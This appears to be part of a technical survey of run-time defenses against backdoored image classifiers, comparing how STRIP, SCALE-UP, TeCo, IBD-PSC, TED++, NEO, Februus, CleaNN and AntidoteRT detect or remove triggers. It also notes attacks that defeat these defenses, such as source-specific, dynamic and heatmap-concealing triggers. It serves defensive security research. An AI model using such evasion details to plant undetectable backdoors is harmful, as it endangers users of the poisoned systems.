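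STRIP's clearest weakness is in detecting source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify triggered images from seven classes as horses. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. To build such a backdoor, the attacker also trains the network on triggered ships and trucks with their correct labels, so that it ignores the trigger on those images. Blending a triggered cat with a ship can therefore weaken the backdoor and raise the entropy. The triggered and clean scores still had different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concede that a defender without triggered images could not reliably separate them.

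### SCALE-UP and TeCo: detection from labels alone

Some online services return only a label, without probabilities. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for these services that brightens the image instead of blending it. The defender makes five copies of the image, multiplies the pixel values by 3 in the first copy and by 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the others, caps the results at the maximum brightness, and submits the copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives 0.8. A clean image tends to lose its label as it washes out, while a triggered one often keeps it. The defender flags images that score above a threshold and does not need any clean images.

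Guo and colleagues prove this effect for a simplified model as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison far less of the training set, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the method works in practice. The experiments are better evidence, because even with only 0.4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, SCALE-UP reliably detected the triggered images that fooled the network.

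Most papers on these detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many clean images a detector will flag in use.

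SCALE-UP's average AUROC over six attacks was 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its lowest scores, 0.816 and 0.763, were against a clean-label attack whose trigger is a subtle perturbation of the whole image. The defense slowed inference by about 5% when the network processed all copies in one batch.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that the cap on brightness causes errors in both directions. Multiplying pixel values can turn the area around a white square trigger white too, which hides the trigger. A clean picture made up of black and white pixels hardly changes, so it keeps its label.

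False positives were common in their tests. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flagged 72.7% of clean images from the target class and 29.0% of those from other classes, or about a third of all clean images. Its AUROC on the same attack was 0.962, so a different threshold might help, but with five copies the score has only six possible values. Guo and colleagues suggest using some clean images to adjust the score for each class, because brightened images keep their labels more often in some classes than in others. In their own tests, 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

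*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which also requires only predicted labels and no clean images. TeCo applies 15 types of corruption, such as random noise, to the input at five levels of severity. For each type, the defender records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

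Suppose the defender uses only five types of corruption. A clean image's label might change at levels 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, because two of the corruptions destroy the trigger at level 1 and the other three leave it working, which is scored as 6. The standard deviation is then 2.45, so a threshold of 1 separates the two images. But a trigger that survived every corruption would give 6 each time, and TeCo would not flag it because the standard deviation would be zero.

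TeCo's full test needs up to 75 queries beyond the original one, though the defender can stop testing a corruption once the label changes. Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.943 over seven attacks, five data sets and several network types. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every model, average accuracy at telling clean from triggered images was only about 79%. The lowest AUROC was 0.682, for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. With a convolutional network on the same data set, the AUROC for BadNets was 0.911, so the weakness depends on the network as well as the trigger.

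### IBD-PSC and TED++: detection from inside the network

Hou and colleagues' method, IBD-PSC, avoids SCALE-UP's brightness limit by scaling the network's parameters instead of the pixels. It modifies batch normalization layers, which standardize activations, multiply them by a learned factor and add a learned constant. Multiplying both the factor and the constant by 1.5 in several layers makes the activations much larger. The network's confidence in its original label then tends to fall for clean images but not for triggered ones.

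The defender works backward from the last of these layers, scaling more of them until the network misclassifies over 60% of a set of 100 clean images. This is the first of five altered networks, and each of the others has one more scaled layer than the one before. At run time, the defender averages the five networks' confidence in the label the original network predicted and flags the image if the average is above 0.9. The method requires access to the network's weights and makes five extra predictions per image.

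IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.94 in all the main tests, which covered seven attacks on each of three data sets. The attacks included Blended and WaNet, which had defeated STRIP on CIFAR-10. Against BadNets, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images in the target class and 1.9% in the other classes, far fewer than SCALE-UP did.

WaNet was harder for IBD-PSC, which had an AUROC of 0.984 but flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class and 8.2% of other clean images. Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that large enough activations push any input toward the target label. A clean image from the target class would then keep its label, as a triggered image does. For most attacks, this caused few false positives because the scaled networks moved these clean images into other classes. Hou and colleagues did not expect this and could not explain it.

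IBD-PSC's main weakness is again source-specific triggers. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on SSDT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes and differs from image to image, and reported an AUROC of 0.485 on CIFAR-10, 0.531 on GTSRB and 0.335 on Tiny ImageNet.

TED++ detects triggers by following an image's latent representation from layer to layer. A clean image of a horse should stay close to other horse images throughout. A cat image with a trigger that makes the classifier predict "horse" starts among images of other classes and joins the horse images only in later layers. At each layer, the defender sorts a set of clean images, such as 50 from CIFAR-10 with five per class, by their distance from the incoming image and records the position of the first one with the predicted label. A position of 1 means that the nearest image has that label.

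An earlier version, TED, used these positions alone. But the nearest clean image can be far away, especially when the defender has only a few clean images. TED++ therefore sets a distance limit based on how far apart clean images of the same class lie. If the nearest clean image with the predicted label is beyond this limit, the incoming image gets the worst possible position, 50 in this example. The defender then uses principal component analysis to find the usual patterns in the sequences of positions for clean images, and flags an image whose sequence does not fit them.

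TED++ requires white-box access and at least two clean images per class, but it needs no passes through the network beyond the ordinary one. With five clean images per class, its average AUROC was 0.967 on CIFAR-10, 0.958 on GTSRB and 0.892 on Tiny ImageNet. Against the SSDT attack, its AUROC on the same datasets was 0.998, 0.958 and 0.792, respectively.

TED++ had the highest average score on all three data sets, but IBD-PSC scored higher on three of the four attacks tried on Tiny ImageNet and on five of the nine tried on CIFAR-10. The lowest TED++ score on CIFAR-10 was 0.917, against WaNet. A defender worried about source-specific triggers has good reason to prefer TED++. Neither detector is clearly better against warps and overlays, since IBD-PSC scored higher against WaNet and Blended on CIFAR-10, while TED++ scored higher against both on GTSRB.

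### The same detectors in different hands

Several of these papers tested the same detectors against the same attacks. The table compares their AUROC values on CIFAR-10.

| Detector and attack | Guo and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, BadNets | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.931 | 0.641 |
| STRIP, Blended | – | 0.726 | 0.453 | 0.739 |
| STRIP, Input-Aware | – | 0.283 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
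| STRIP, WaNet | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 0.971 | – | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| SCALE-UP, Blended | – | – | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 0.918 | – | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| TeCo, Blended | – | 0.935 | 0.675 | – |
| TeCo, WaNet | – | 0.915 | 0.923 | – |
| IBD-PSC, Blended | – | – | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| IBD-PSC, WaNet | – | – | 0.984 | 0.974 |

In all four papers, STRIP did no better than guessing against WaNet, probably because blending in another picture disrupts the slight warp. Results for the Input-Aware attack vary widely. An AUROC of 0.283 means that triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on. The choice of network may explain part of the variation. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that STRIP's AUROC against this attack was 0.421 with a convolutional network and 0.944 with a transformer.

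SCALE-UP did much worse against WaNet in other researchers' tests than in its original paper, as did TeCo against Blended. IBD-PSC's results held up better when TED++ retested it, but that test was not fully independent because two of IBD-PSC's developers also worked on TED++. A high score in a detector's original paper is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another network, even against the same attack.

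### Why a flag does not reveal the true label

A defender cannot recover an input's true class from the scores that STRIP, SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and TeCo compute. Suppose images of a cat and a dog both carry a trigger that makes the network output "horse". STRIP gives both images an entropy close to zero. Entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, not on which classes receive it. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC measure how stable the "horse" prediction is, but the defender now has reason to distrust that label. TeCo records when the label changes, but not what it changes to.

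A correct flag suggests that the target label is wrong. Ruling it out leaves nine classes on CIFAR-10 and 42 on GTSRB, so a random guess among the remaining classes would be right about 11% and 2.4% of the time, respectively. Even with a perfect detector, poisoned accuracy depends entirely on the repair that follows, and it is zero if the system rejects the image.

The defender can't reliably recover the true label from the altered predictions that produced the score. These detectors damage the image or the network until predictions for clean images break down, while a repair needs predictions that stay correct. IBD-PSC deliberately uses networks that get most clean images wrong. When STRIP's blending disables a trigger, the network may recognize the truck in the added picture instead of the original cat. SCALE-UP's brightened copies have often lost the details needed to recognize the object.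 Some of TeCo's corruptions may remove the trigger and leave the object recognizable, but if different corruptions produce different labels, the defender can't tell which one to trust.

TED++ leaves the input image intact, and a cat image with a trigger may lie close to clean cat images in some layers. But the TED++ score records only the rank, by distance from the input, of the first image with the predicted label, so it discards the classes of the closer images. Reading the true class from an earlier layer is also unreliable, as Li, Xiang and colleagues found with their in-flight defense.

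Hou and colleagues state that IBD-PSC cannot recover the true class or remove the backdoor. Flagged images may still help with repair because they give the defender real examples of the trigger, which Neural Cleanse would have to reconstruct by searching. Abbasi and colleagues describe methods that detect triggered inputs and then prune the network, using only a small batch of run-time images.

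## Februus and CleaNN: removing the trigger from the image

If a trigger occupies one part of an image, a defender can try to remove the trigger and classify what is left. NEO, Februus and CleaNN, published in 2019 and 2020, were early attempts to recover the correct label this way at run time.

### NEO: covering one spot at a time

In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) introduced NEO, a black-box method that needs only the model's predicted labels and some clean images. The defender paints a square of the image's dominant color at a random position and classifies the image again, repeating this up to 400 times. If the label changes, the square may have covered either the trigger or an important part of the object. To find out which, the defender pastes the covered pixels into clean images of the newly predicted class.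 If most of those images change label too, the pixels contain a trigger, and the new label becomes the repaired prediction. For later images, the defender only has to cover the same position.

In a stream of 500 face images, 50 of them triggered, covering alone flagged 43 triggered images and 39 clean ones. Adding the pasting test eliminated all 39 false positives and kept all 43 correct detections. The final detection rate was 86% on faces, 76% on American traffic signs and 100% on MNIST, with a false positive rate of at most 1.8%.

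Udeshi and colleagues measured repair on 547 stop signs. Without a trigger, the model classified 92.1% of them correctly. Adding a yellow square reduced accuracy to 5.5%, and NEO raised it to 74.2%. With flower and bomb triggers, accuracy after repair was 81.0% and 76.1%, respectively.

NEO took as little as 4.4 milliseconds per image, but only on MNIST when a triggered image appeared early in the stream. On traffic signs it averaged between 14 and 66 seconds per image. Most of that time went into searching for the trigger, which the defender has to do on every image until the first triggered one arrives. Udeshi and colleagues expect attackers to use a backdoor soon after deployment, but an attacker who waits for months would keep the slow search running until then. According to the *input_filtering* documentation of TrojanZoo, a software library that includes a version of NEO, the method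 also assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size.

### Februus: finding the trigger with a heatmap

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) avoids the search by using the network's gradients to locate the trigger, so it requires white-box access. It uses Grad-CAM to produce a saliency heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the network's prediction.

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of activations that shows where in the image the network found a particular feature. Let y be the network's score for the predicted label and aᵢ(k, l) the activation of map i at position (k, l). Grad-CAM gives each map a weight equal to the average gradient of y over the Z positions in the grid,

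αᵢ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂aᵢ(k, l),

and calculates the heatmap as

max(0, Σᵢ αᵢ·aᵢ).

Suppose one map responds to the octagon of a stop sign and another to a yellow square. If the backdoored network predicts "speed limit", the map for the square might have a weight of 2 and the map for the octagon might have a weight of −0.5. The heatmap is then bright at the square and zero over the rest of the sign.

The defender rescales the heatmap to between 0 and 1 and paints a neutral color over the area above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the image. Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each data set, choosing the lowest value that reduced accuracy on clean held-out images by less than 2%.

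Leaving the hole empty can lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus fills it with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator network learns to fill holes in clean, unlabeled images, while two discriminator networks learn to tell its results from real pictures. One discriminator looks at the whole image and the other only at the filled region. For an original image x, a filled image x̂ and a mask h equal to 1 inside the hole, the generator minimizes the average of

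‖h ⊙ (x̂ − x)‖ − γ·(D₁(x̂) + D₂(x̂)),

where D₁ and D₂ are the discriminators' scores for realism and γ sets their importance. The first term rewards accurate pixels and the second rewards plausible ones. The training holes vary in size and position because the defender doesn't know where a trigger will appear. At run time, the original classifier labels the filled image.

### What Februus recovered

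Doan and colleagues tested Februus on networks with BadNets backdoors. The triggers were a flower for both CIFAR-10 and Belgian traffic signs (BTSR), a Post-it note for GTSRB signs, and a flag on the shirt or a tattoo on the face for a face data set (VGGFace2). Before the defense, every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images. The last column of the table shows how common triggered images must be before Februus raises overall accuracy. These values come from the condition derived earlier and assume that the undefended network gets every triggered image wrong.

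| Data set | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Poisoned accuracy after | Attack success after | Break-even share of triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| GTSRB | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% | 1.7% |
| BTSR | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| VGGFace2 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% | 0.08% |

Februus purifies every image, so it has no detection rate. It did little harm to clean images in these tests, but Doan and colleagues had chosen the threshold to limit that harm. On both traffic-sign data sets, the network did better on purified triggered images than on purified clean ones. A likely reason is that the heatmap marks the sticker on a triggered sign but part of the sign itself on a clean one.

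Februus also partly worked against source-specific triggers, which STRIP could not reliably detect. Doan and colleagues trained a face-recognition network whose trigger worked on 50 of 170 people. Februus lowered attack success from 97.95% to 15.24% and brought accuracy on poisoned images to 83.61%. Removing more of each image could have reduced attack success further, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

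The whole process took 6.32 milliseconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 29.86 milliseconds for the larger face images on a desktop graphics card. SentiNet, an earlier detector that also uses Grad-CAM, took about 23 seconds.

### CleaNN: comparing the image with clean ones

Februus needs a GAN and a gradient calculation for every image, which may be too much for a small processor in a vehicle or camera. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a defense designed for such devices. CleaNN looks for anything that doesn't fit the patterns of ordinary images, first in the pixels and then in the latent representation. It needs the network's weights and a small set of clean, unlabeled images (430 to 2,622 in the tests).

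The first check divides the image into patches of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns. Natural images consist mostly of low-frequency waves, while artificial triggers often contain sharp edges and fine detail, which require high frequencies.

CleaNN then tries to rebuild each transformed patch x from a dictionary D of 1,000 clean ones. It looks for a vector of weights v that makes

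‖x − D·v‖

small while using only five entries of the dictionary. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the entry that best matches x, subtracts what that entry explains, and repeats the process on the remainder, refitting all the weights at each step. A clean patch should leave a small error, and a patch with part of a trigger should leave a large one.

To decide what counts as large, the defender records the reconstruction errors on held-out clean images and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ. The distance of a new error e is

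(e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ.

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often clean patches can exceed a given distance, whatever the shape of their distribution. With enough clean samples, at most a share d/ε² of patches have a distance of ε² or more, where d is the number of values in e. An image with n patches therefore has a false positive rate of at most

1 − (1 − d/ε²)ⁿ.

A 32 × 32 image has 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so keeping this limit at 5% for the whole image requires a limit of about 0.08% per patch. STRIP's threshold, by comparison, relies on clean scores following a normal distribution. CleaNN also discards small, isolated groups of suspicious patches, which are usually false alarms, before blanking out the remaining suspicious patches.

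A real sticker may have the same frequencies as any other object, so CleaNN repeats the procedure on the latent representation near the end of the network. It compresses the representation, rebuilds it from a second dictionary and tests the reconstruction error. The final layer classifies the rebuilt version instead of the original. If the trigger's contribution doesn't resemble anything in clean images, the reconstruction leaves it out, and the network can predict the true label without retraining.

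### Near-perfect detection, uneven repair

Javaheripi and colleagues tested CleaNN on BadNets patches and on two Trojan Attack triggers for face recognition, a square and a watermark.

| Data set and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after | Poisoned accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 4 square | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| GTSRB, 4 × 4 square | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
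| GTSRB, 6 × 6 Firefox logo | 92.6% | 92.2% | 1.7% | 83.5% |
| Faces, 59 × 59 square | 74.9% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Faces, watermark | 74.9% | 72.9% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The attack success column mostly measures detection. Javaheripi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if both checks miss the trigger and the network outputs the target label, so a flagged image counts as a failed attack whatever label it receives. By this definition, attacks succeeded on about 1.7% of images with the Firefox logo and on none with the other triggers. Javaheripi and colleagues also count a wrongly flagged clean image as an error, so the two-point fall in accuracy for the watermark corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.7%.

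Accuracy on poisoned images varied far more. CleaNN detected the watermark as reliably as the small square on MNIST, but identified the right person less than half the time. The watermark covers a large part of the face, and blanking it out doesn't restore what it hid.

In the same comparison, Februus had a higher poisoned accuracy on GTSRB than CleaNN (96.5% against 94.7%), but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, while CleaNN didn't lower it. CleaNN was also much easier to set up, taking about 11 seconds to prepare for GTSRB.

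In ordinary software, CleaNN processed only 11 GTSRB images per second on an embedded processor and 28 on a server graphics card. Matching pursuit takes most of this time because each step depends on the one before, which limits the benefit of a graphics card's ability to do many calculations at once. Javaheripi and colleagues therefore implemented it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. Their circuit keeps the data in on-chip memory and updates the previous fit at each step instead of starting again. It ran the reconstruction up to 10 times faster than a conventional processor and 18 times faster than a graphics card.

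### When the trigger cannot be cut out

All three systems work best when the trigger is small and separate from whatever identifies the object. Doan and colleagues tested this with Februus by enlarging the Post-it note on GTSRB signs. Accuracy on poisoned images began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image, and was 80.61% at 25% coverage. Attack success was only 1.93% at that size, so Februus had almost always disabled the trigger. A GAN can fill the hole with something that looks like a traffic sign, but if the note covered the number on a speed-limit sign, the GAN may fill in the wrong one.

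*HaS-Nets* (2020) argues, without measuring it, that a trigger covering the whole image makes the heatmap highlight too much of the image for any GAN to restore. The heatmap can also highlight the wrong region. In *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024), which uses a semantic feature as the trigger, Grad-CAM marked the main object in triggered images just as it did in clean ones. Februus would then remove part of the object and could leave the trigger in place.

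CleaNN's check of the latent representation doesn't require a local trigger, so it might handle some of these attacks. However, Javaheripi and colleagues did not test a warp or a faint overlay. A smooth warp like WaNet's adds little fine detail, which would make it hard to detect from its frequencies.

A clean image has no trigger, but Grad-CAM still marks whatever drives the prediction, usually the object. The threshold therefore has to balance repair against damage to clean images. *Mask and Restore* (2023), which tested Februus as a competing method, found it "quite sensitive" to this setting. Lowering the threshold generally raised poisoned accuracy but reduced clean accuracy. The best value differed between attacks, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose it in advance.

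To limit the damage, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) puts a black square over the brightest point of the heatmap and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This assumes the defender knows the approximate size of the trigger, which typically covers 2–5% of the image. AntidoteRT instead averages heatmaps over many images to separate the trigger from the objects.

Trigger removal can work less well when the trigger changes from image to image, even if the trigger is local. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Februus reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.25% for a fixed trigger, but only to between 72% and 82% for three attacks with changing triggers. Nguyen and Tran argue that defenses of this kind rely on a shared trigger because they test a suspected trigger by pasting it into clean images. That is true of NEO, but Februus has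 no such step and calculates a new heatmap for every image, so its failure must have another cause. Perhaps the heatmap misses part of the trigger.

An attacker who controls training can also try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. When Doan and colleagues trained networks to do this, strong concealment weakened the backdoor and reduced the network's accuracy and confidence. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a more successful attack, in which the heatmap looked normal and the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after Februus processed the images.

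## AntidoteRT: detection rules read from neurons, and masking of the trigger

AntidoteRT, which Usman and colleagues published in 2022, locates the trigger once, before deployment, by averaging heatmaps over many images, whereas Februus calculates a new heatmap for every image. At run time, AntidoteRT compares each image's activations with a list of rules and masks the trigger's position only if a rule matches. To build the rules, the defender needs a set of images that carry the attacker's trigger, with their true labels. None of the earlier run-time defenses requires such a set.

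### What the defender starts with

Usman and colleagues assume an ordinary software testing setting. A tester runs a finished classifier on some images, notices strange answers and wants to fix the problem without retraining the network. The tester has white-box access, a few thousand clean images and a smaller number of triggered ones, and knows the correct label for every image.

The tester only has to record whether each of the network's answers was right. They don't need the training data or a clean copy of each triggered image, and they don't need to know whether the network has a backdoor, which images carry a trigger or which label is the target.

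### Learning rules from the neurons

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the tool that produces the rules. Each rule has two parts. The first is a list of conditions on the neurons of one layer, such as

N₁(x) > V₁ and N₂(x) ≤ V₂,

where Nᵢ(x) is the value of neuron i for image x and Vᵢ is a threshold. The second is a statement about the output, such as "the network wrongly answers 28". The original version of Prophecy only distinguished neurons that were on (above zero) from neurons that were off. For AntidoteRT, Usman and colleagues let the thresholds take any value, because a large positive activation can affect the output differently from a small one.

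The defender runs all the test images through the network and records the neuron values in the last dense layer before the output. In a dense layer, each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Usman and colleagues chose this layer because earlier layers mostly extract features, while the last dense layers combine those features into a decision.

The defender then gives each image a new label that combines the network's answer with "correct" or "wrong", and trains a decision tree to predict this label from the neuron values. The algorithm splits the images into two groups using the neuron and threshold that best separate the labels, then repeats this on each group. A group that the tree does not split further is a leaf, and the conditions on the path to it form a rule. Prophecy keeps only rules whose leaf contains a single label. The number of images in the leaf is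 the rule's support.

The following example uses invented values for two neurons. The target label is 28, which means "watch for children" in GTSRB.

| Image | Network's answer | Neuron A | Neuron B | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch for children" sign | 28 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 28, correct |
| "Watch for children" sign | 28 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 28, correct |
| Stop sign | Stop | 4.1 | 0.3 | Stop, correct |
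| Stop sign with white square | 28 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 28, wrong |
| Speed-limit sign with white square | 28 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 28, wrong |

Splitting the images at A = 2.5 separates the two genuine "watch for children" signs from the rest. Splitting the rest at B = 1.2 separates the clean stop sign from the two triggered images. The resulting rule is "if A > 2.5 and B > 1.2, the network wrongly outputs 28", with a support of 2.

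The defender takes the label in the misclassification rule with the highest support to be the target label. AntidoteRT keeps all the misclassification rules for this label and discards those for other labels. It would therefore have no rules for a second backdoor with a different target.

Usman and colleagues justify this step by arguing that a backdoored network is accurate on clean images, so most of its errors probably come from the trigger. That was not true in all of their tests. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 18% of clean images, or around 890 of the 5,000 clean test images, while the smallest test had only about 50 triggered images. The method still worked fairly well, probably because triggered images end up together, since they share one cause, while ordinary errors have many causes and are spread across many small leaves.

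Results from Gopinath and colleagues support this explanation. In a digit classifier without a backdoor, one rule for wrong answers had a support of 54 but matched only 30% of the errors on new images. A fifth of the images it matched were classified correctly. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, a rule for wrong answers matched only 8% of new errors. Rules for correct answers did much better. One rule for the digit 5 matched 78% of new fives and no other images.

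A program called a solver can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every input within certain limits. Gopinath and colleagues proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but their proof of another rule was still incomplete after 20 minutes. AntidoteRT uses its rules without proving them and treats high support as evidence that they are reliable. A proof could show that the network answers 28 whenever the conditions hold, but not that 28 is wrong, because that depends on what the image shows.

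### Finding the trigger's pixels

The defender next looks for the part of the image that causes the errors. Usman and colleagues use heatmaps from GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients at different positions instead of averaging them equally. A single heatmap can be noisy and usually highlights features specific to its image, so AntidoteRT averages the heatmaps of all the images that match the same rule.

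Let H_p[i] be the average heatmap value at pixel i over the images that match rule p, and H_c[i] the average over all correctly classified images. The defender divides each average heatmap by its total,

H′[i] = H[i] / Σⱼ H[j],

so that both add up to 1, and subtracts one from the other:

Δ_p[i] = H′_p[i] − H′_c[i].

A large positive value means that a pixel matters much more for the wrong answers than for the correct ones. The subtraction removes places that matter for every sign, such as the middle of the image. Usman and colleagues took the idea from software debugging, where programmers find a fault by comparing failing tests with passing ones.

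Suppose an image has only four regions, with these invented values:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for images that match the rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Share of total | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average for correctly classified images | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of total | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.40 |

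The differences are highest in the bottom right corner, so the trigger is probably there. In a real image, the defender stores the pixels with the highest differences as the mask for that rule. Usman and colleagues tried masks covering 2%, 5% and 10% of the image. They also tried a size chosen to work best on the defender's own images. On a 32 × 32 image, 2% is about 20 pixels and 10% is about 102.

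### Correcting a road sign

Usman and colleagues illustrate the run-time steps with a GTSRB sign from class 25 that has a white square in the bottom right corner. The network classifies the sign as 28. Before accepting this label, AntidoteRT compares the sign's neuron values with the misclassification rules for label 28 and finds a match. It looks up the mask for the matching rule, sets the masked pixels to zero and runs the network again. With the square gone, the network correctly classifies the sign as 25.

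If no rule matches, the original answer stands. If several match, AntidoteRT uses the one with the highest support. (An image can follow only one path through a single decision tree, so this should only matter if the defender combines rules from several trees.)

AntidoteRT needs no gradients or generative network at run time, unlike Februus, and it changes a clean image only if a rule matches. However, its masks are fixed. In these tests the white square was always in the same corner, but a real sticker appears in different parts of the picture depending on the camera's distance and angle. The rules might still detect the sticker because they don't refer to a position, but the mask could cover the wrong pixels.

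### How well it worked on a white square

Usman and colleagues tested AntidoteRT on BadNets backdoors in three networks. Before the defense, the MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.95% and an attack success rate of 97.94%. The corresponding figures were 82.24% and 94.36% for CIFAR-10, and 96.29% and 97.24% for GTSRB.

The AntidoteRT evaluation used half of the clean test images and half of the triggered ones. The rules and masks came from the other clean images and between 1% and 25% of the remaining triggered ones. On MNIST, that was 5,000 clean images and between 50 and 1,250 triggered ones. The results are averages over ten runs of each experiment. The table uses the masks whose size was adjusted to the defender's own images.

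| Data set, share of triggered samples used | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisoned accuracy | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy ÷ detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25% | 86.48% | 0.90% | 85.76% | 98.57% | 99% |
| MNIST, 1% | 54.24% | 0.62% | 30.99% | 98.54% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 83.14% | 1.72% | 62.25% | 81.93% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 75.79% | 1.51% | 47.81% | 82.16% | 63% |
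| GTSRB, 25% | 95.43% | 0.50% | 93.54% | 96.32% | 98% |
| GTSRB, 1% | 91.79% | 0.28% | 70.64% | 96.27% | 77% |

The last column estimates how often masking gives the correct label once AntidoteRT has flagged a triggered image. This estimate may be too high, because poisoned accuracy also includes images that AntidoteRT missed but the network classified correctly anyway. On MNIST, for example, Usman and colleagues made 10,000 triggered images from the 10,000 test images. About a tenth of the test images are sevens, and 7 was the target label, so the network would have classified those correctly without repair. If AntidoteRT flagged none of the sevens, masking gave the correct label for about 88% of flagged images, not 99%.

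The formula for poisoned accuracy also gives a lower limit on how often masking worked. With 25% of the triggered samples, masking must have worked on at least 84% of flagged images on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on GTSRB, even if the network classified every missed image correctly. Detection and masking therefore both worked well on GTSRB. On MNIST, missed triggers accounted for much of the remaining error.

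On CIFAR-10, AntidoteRT missed about 17% of triggered images, and masking failed on at least a quarter of those it flagged. Some of these failures have little to do with the trigger, since the network classifies only 82% of clean images correctly. The masked pixels may also matter more than on MNIST, where the background is already zero and a mask in the corner hardly changes the picture. On a photograph, the mask leaves a black patch.

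Using fewer triggered samples hurt repair more than detection. On GTSRB, when the share of triggered samples went from 25% to 1%, the detection rate fell by less than 4 points, but poisoned accuracy fell by almost 23. Masking worked less often, probably because an average over only a few heatmaps still contains features of the individual images, so the mask covers some of the wrong pixels. On MNIST, with only 50 triggered samples, the rules also got much worse, and the detection rate fell to 54.24%.

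AntidoteRT took at most about 23 minutes to prepare and added about 0.07 seconds per image at run time. This is slower than STRIP on GTSRB and Februus on CIFAR-10, both reported to take just over 6 milliseconds, although the experimenters used different computers. Part of the delay may be avoidable, because Gopinath and colleagues' later version of Prophecy runs a stored decision tree directly instead of searching a list of rules. This reduced inference time for image models by about 70% on average.

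### Comparison with STRIP and Neural Cleanse

Usman and colleagues compared AntidoteRT with STRIP, which only detects triggers, and with Neural Cleanse. Since Neural Cleanse may reconstruct the wrong trigger, they also tested a version of it that received the attacker's real trigger.

| Data set and defense | Detection rate | False positive rate | Poisoned accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
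| MNIST, STRIP | 54.31% | 0.22% | – | – |
| MNIST, Neural Cleanse | 79.69% | 0.35% | 90.90% | 94.62% |
| MNIST, Neural Cleanse with true trigger | 83.35% | 13.17% | 90.29% | 91.92% |
| CIFAR-10, STRIP | 89.10% | 1.73% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse with true trigger | 53.46% | 0.00% | 18.96% | 77.35% |
| GTSRB, STRIP | 0.00% | 0.00% | – | – |
| GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.77% | 93.74% |
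| GTSRB, Neural Cleanse with true trigger | 86.49% | 0.00% | 16.87% | 95.67% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version of Neural Cleanse picked the wrong target label and could neither detect nor repair anything, so it is not in the table. Neural Cleanse's changes to the network affect every image, flagged or not, so its accuracy on poisoned MNIST images can be higher than its detection rate.

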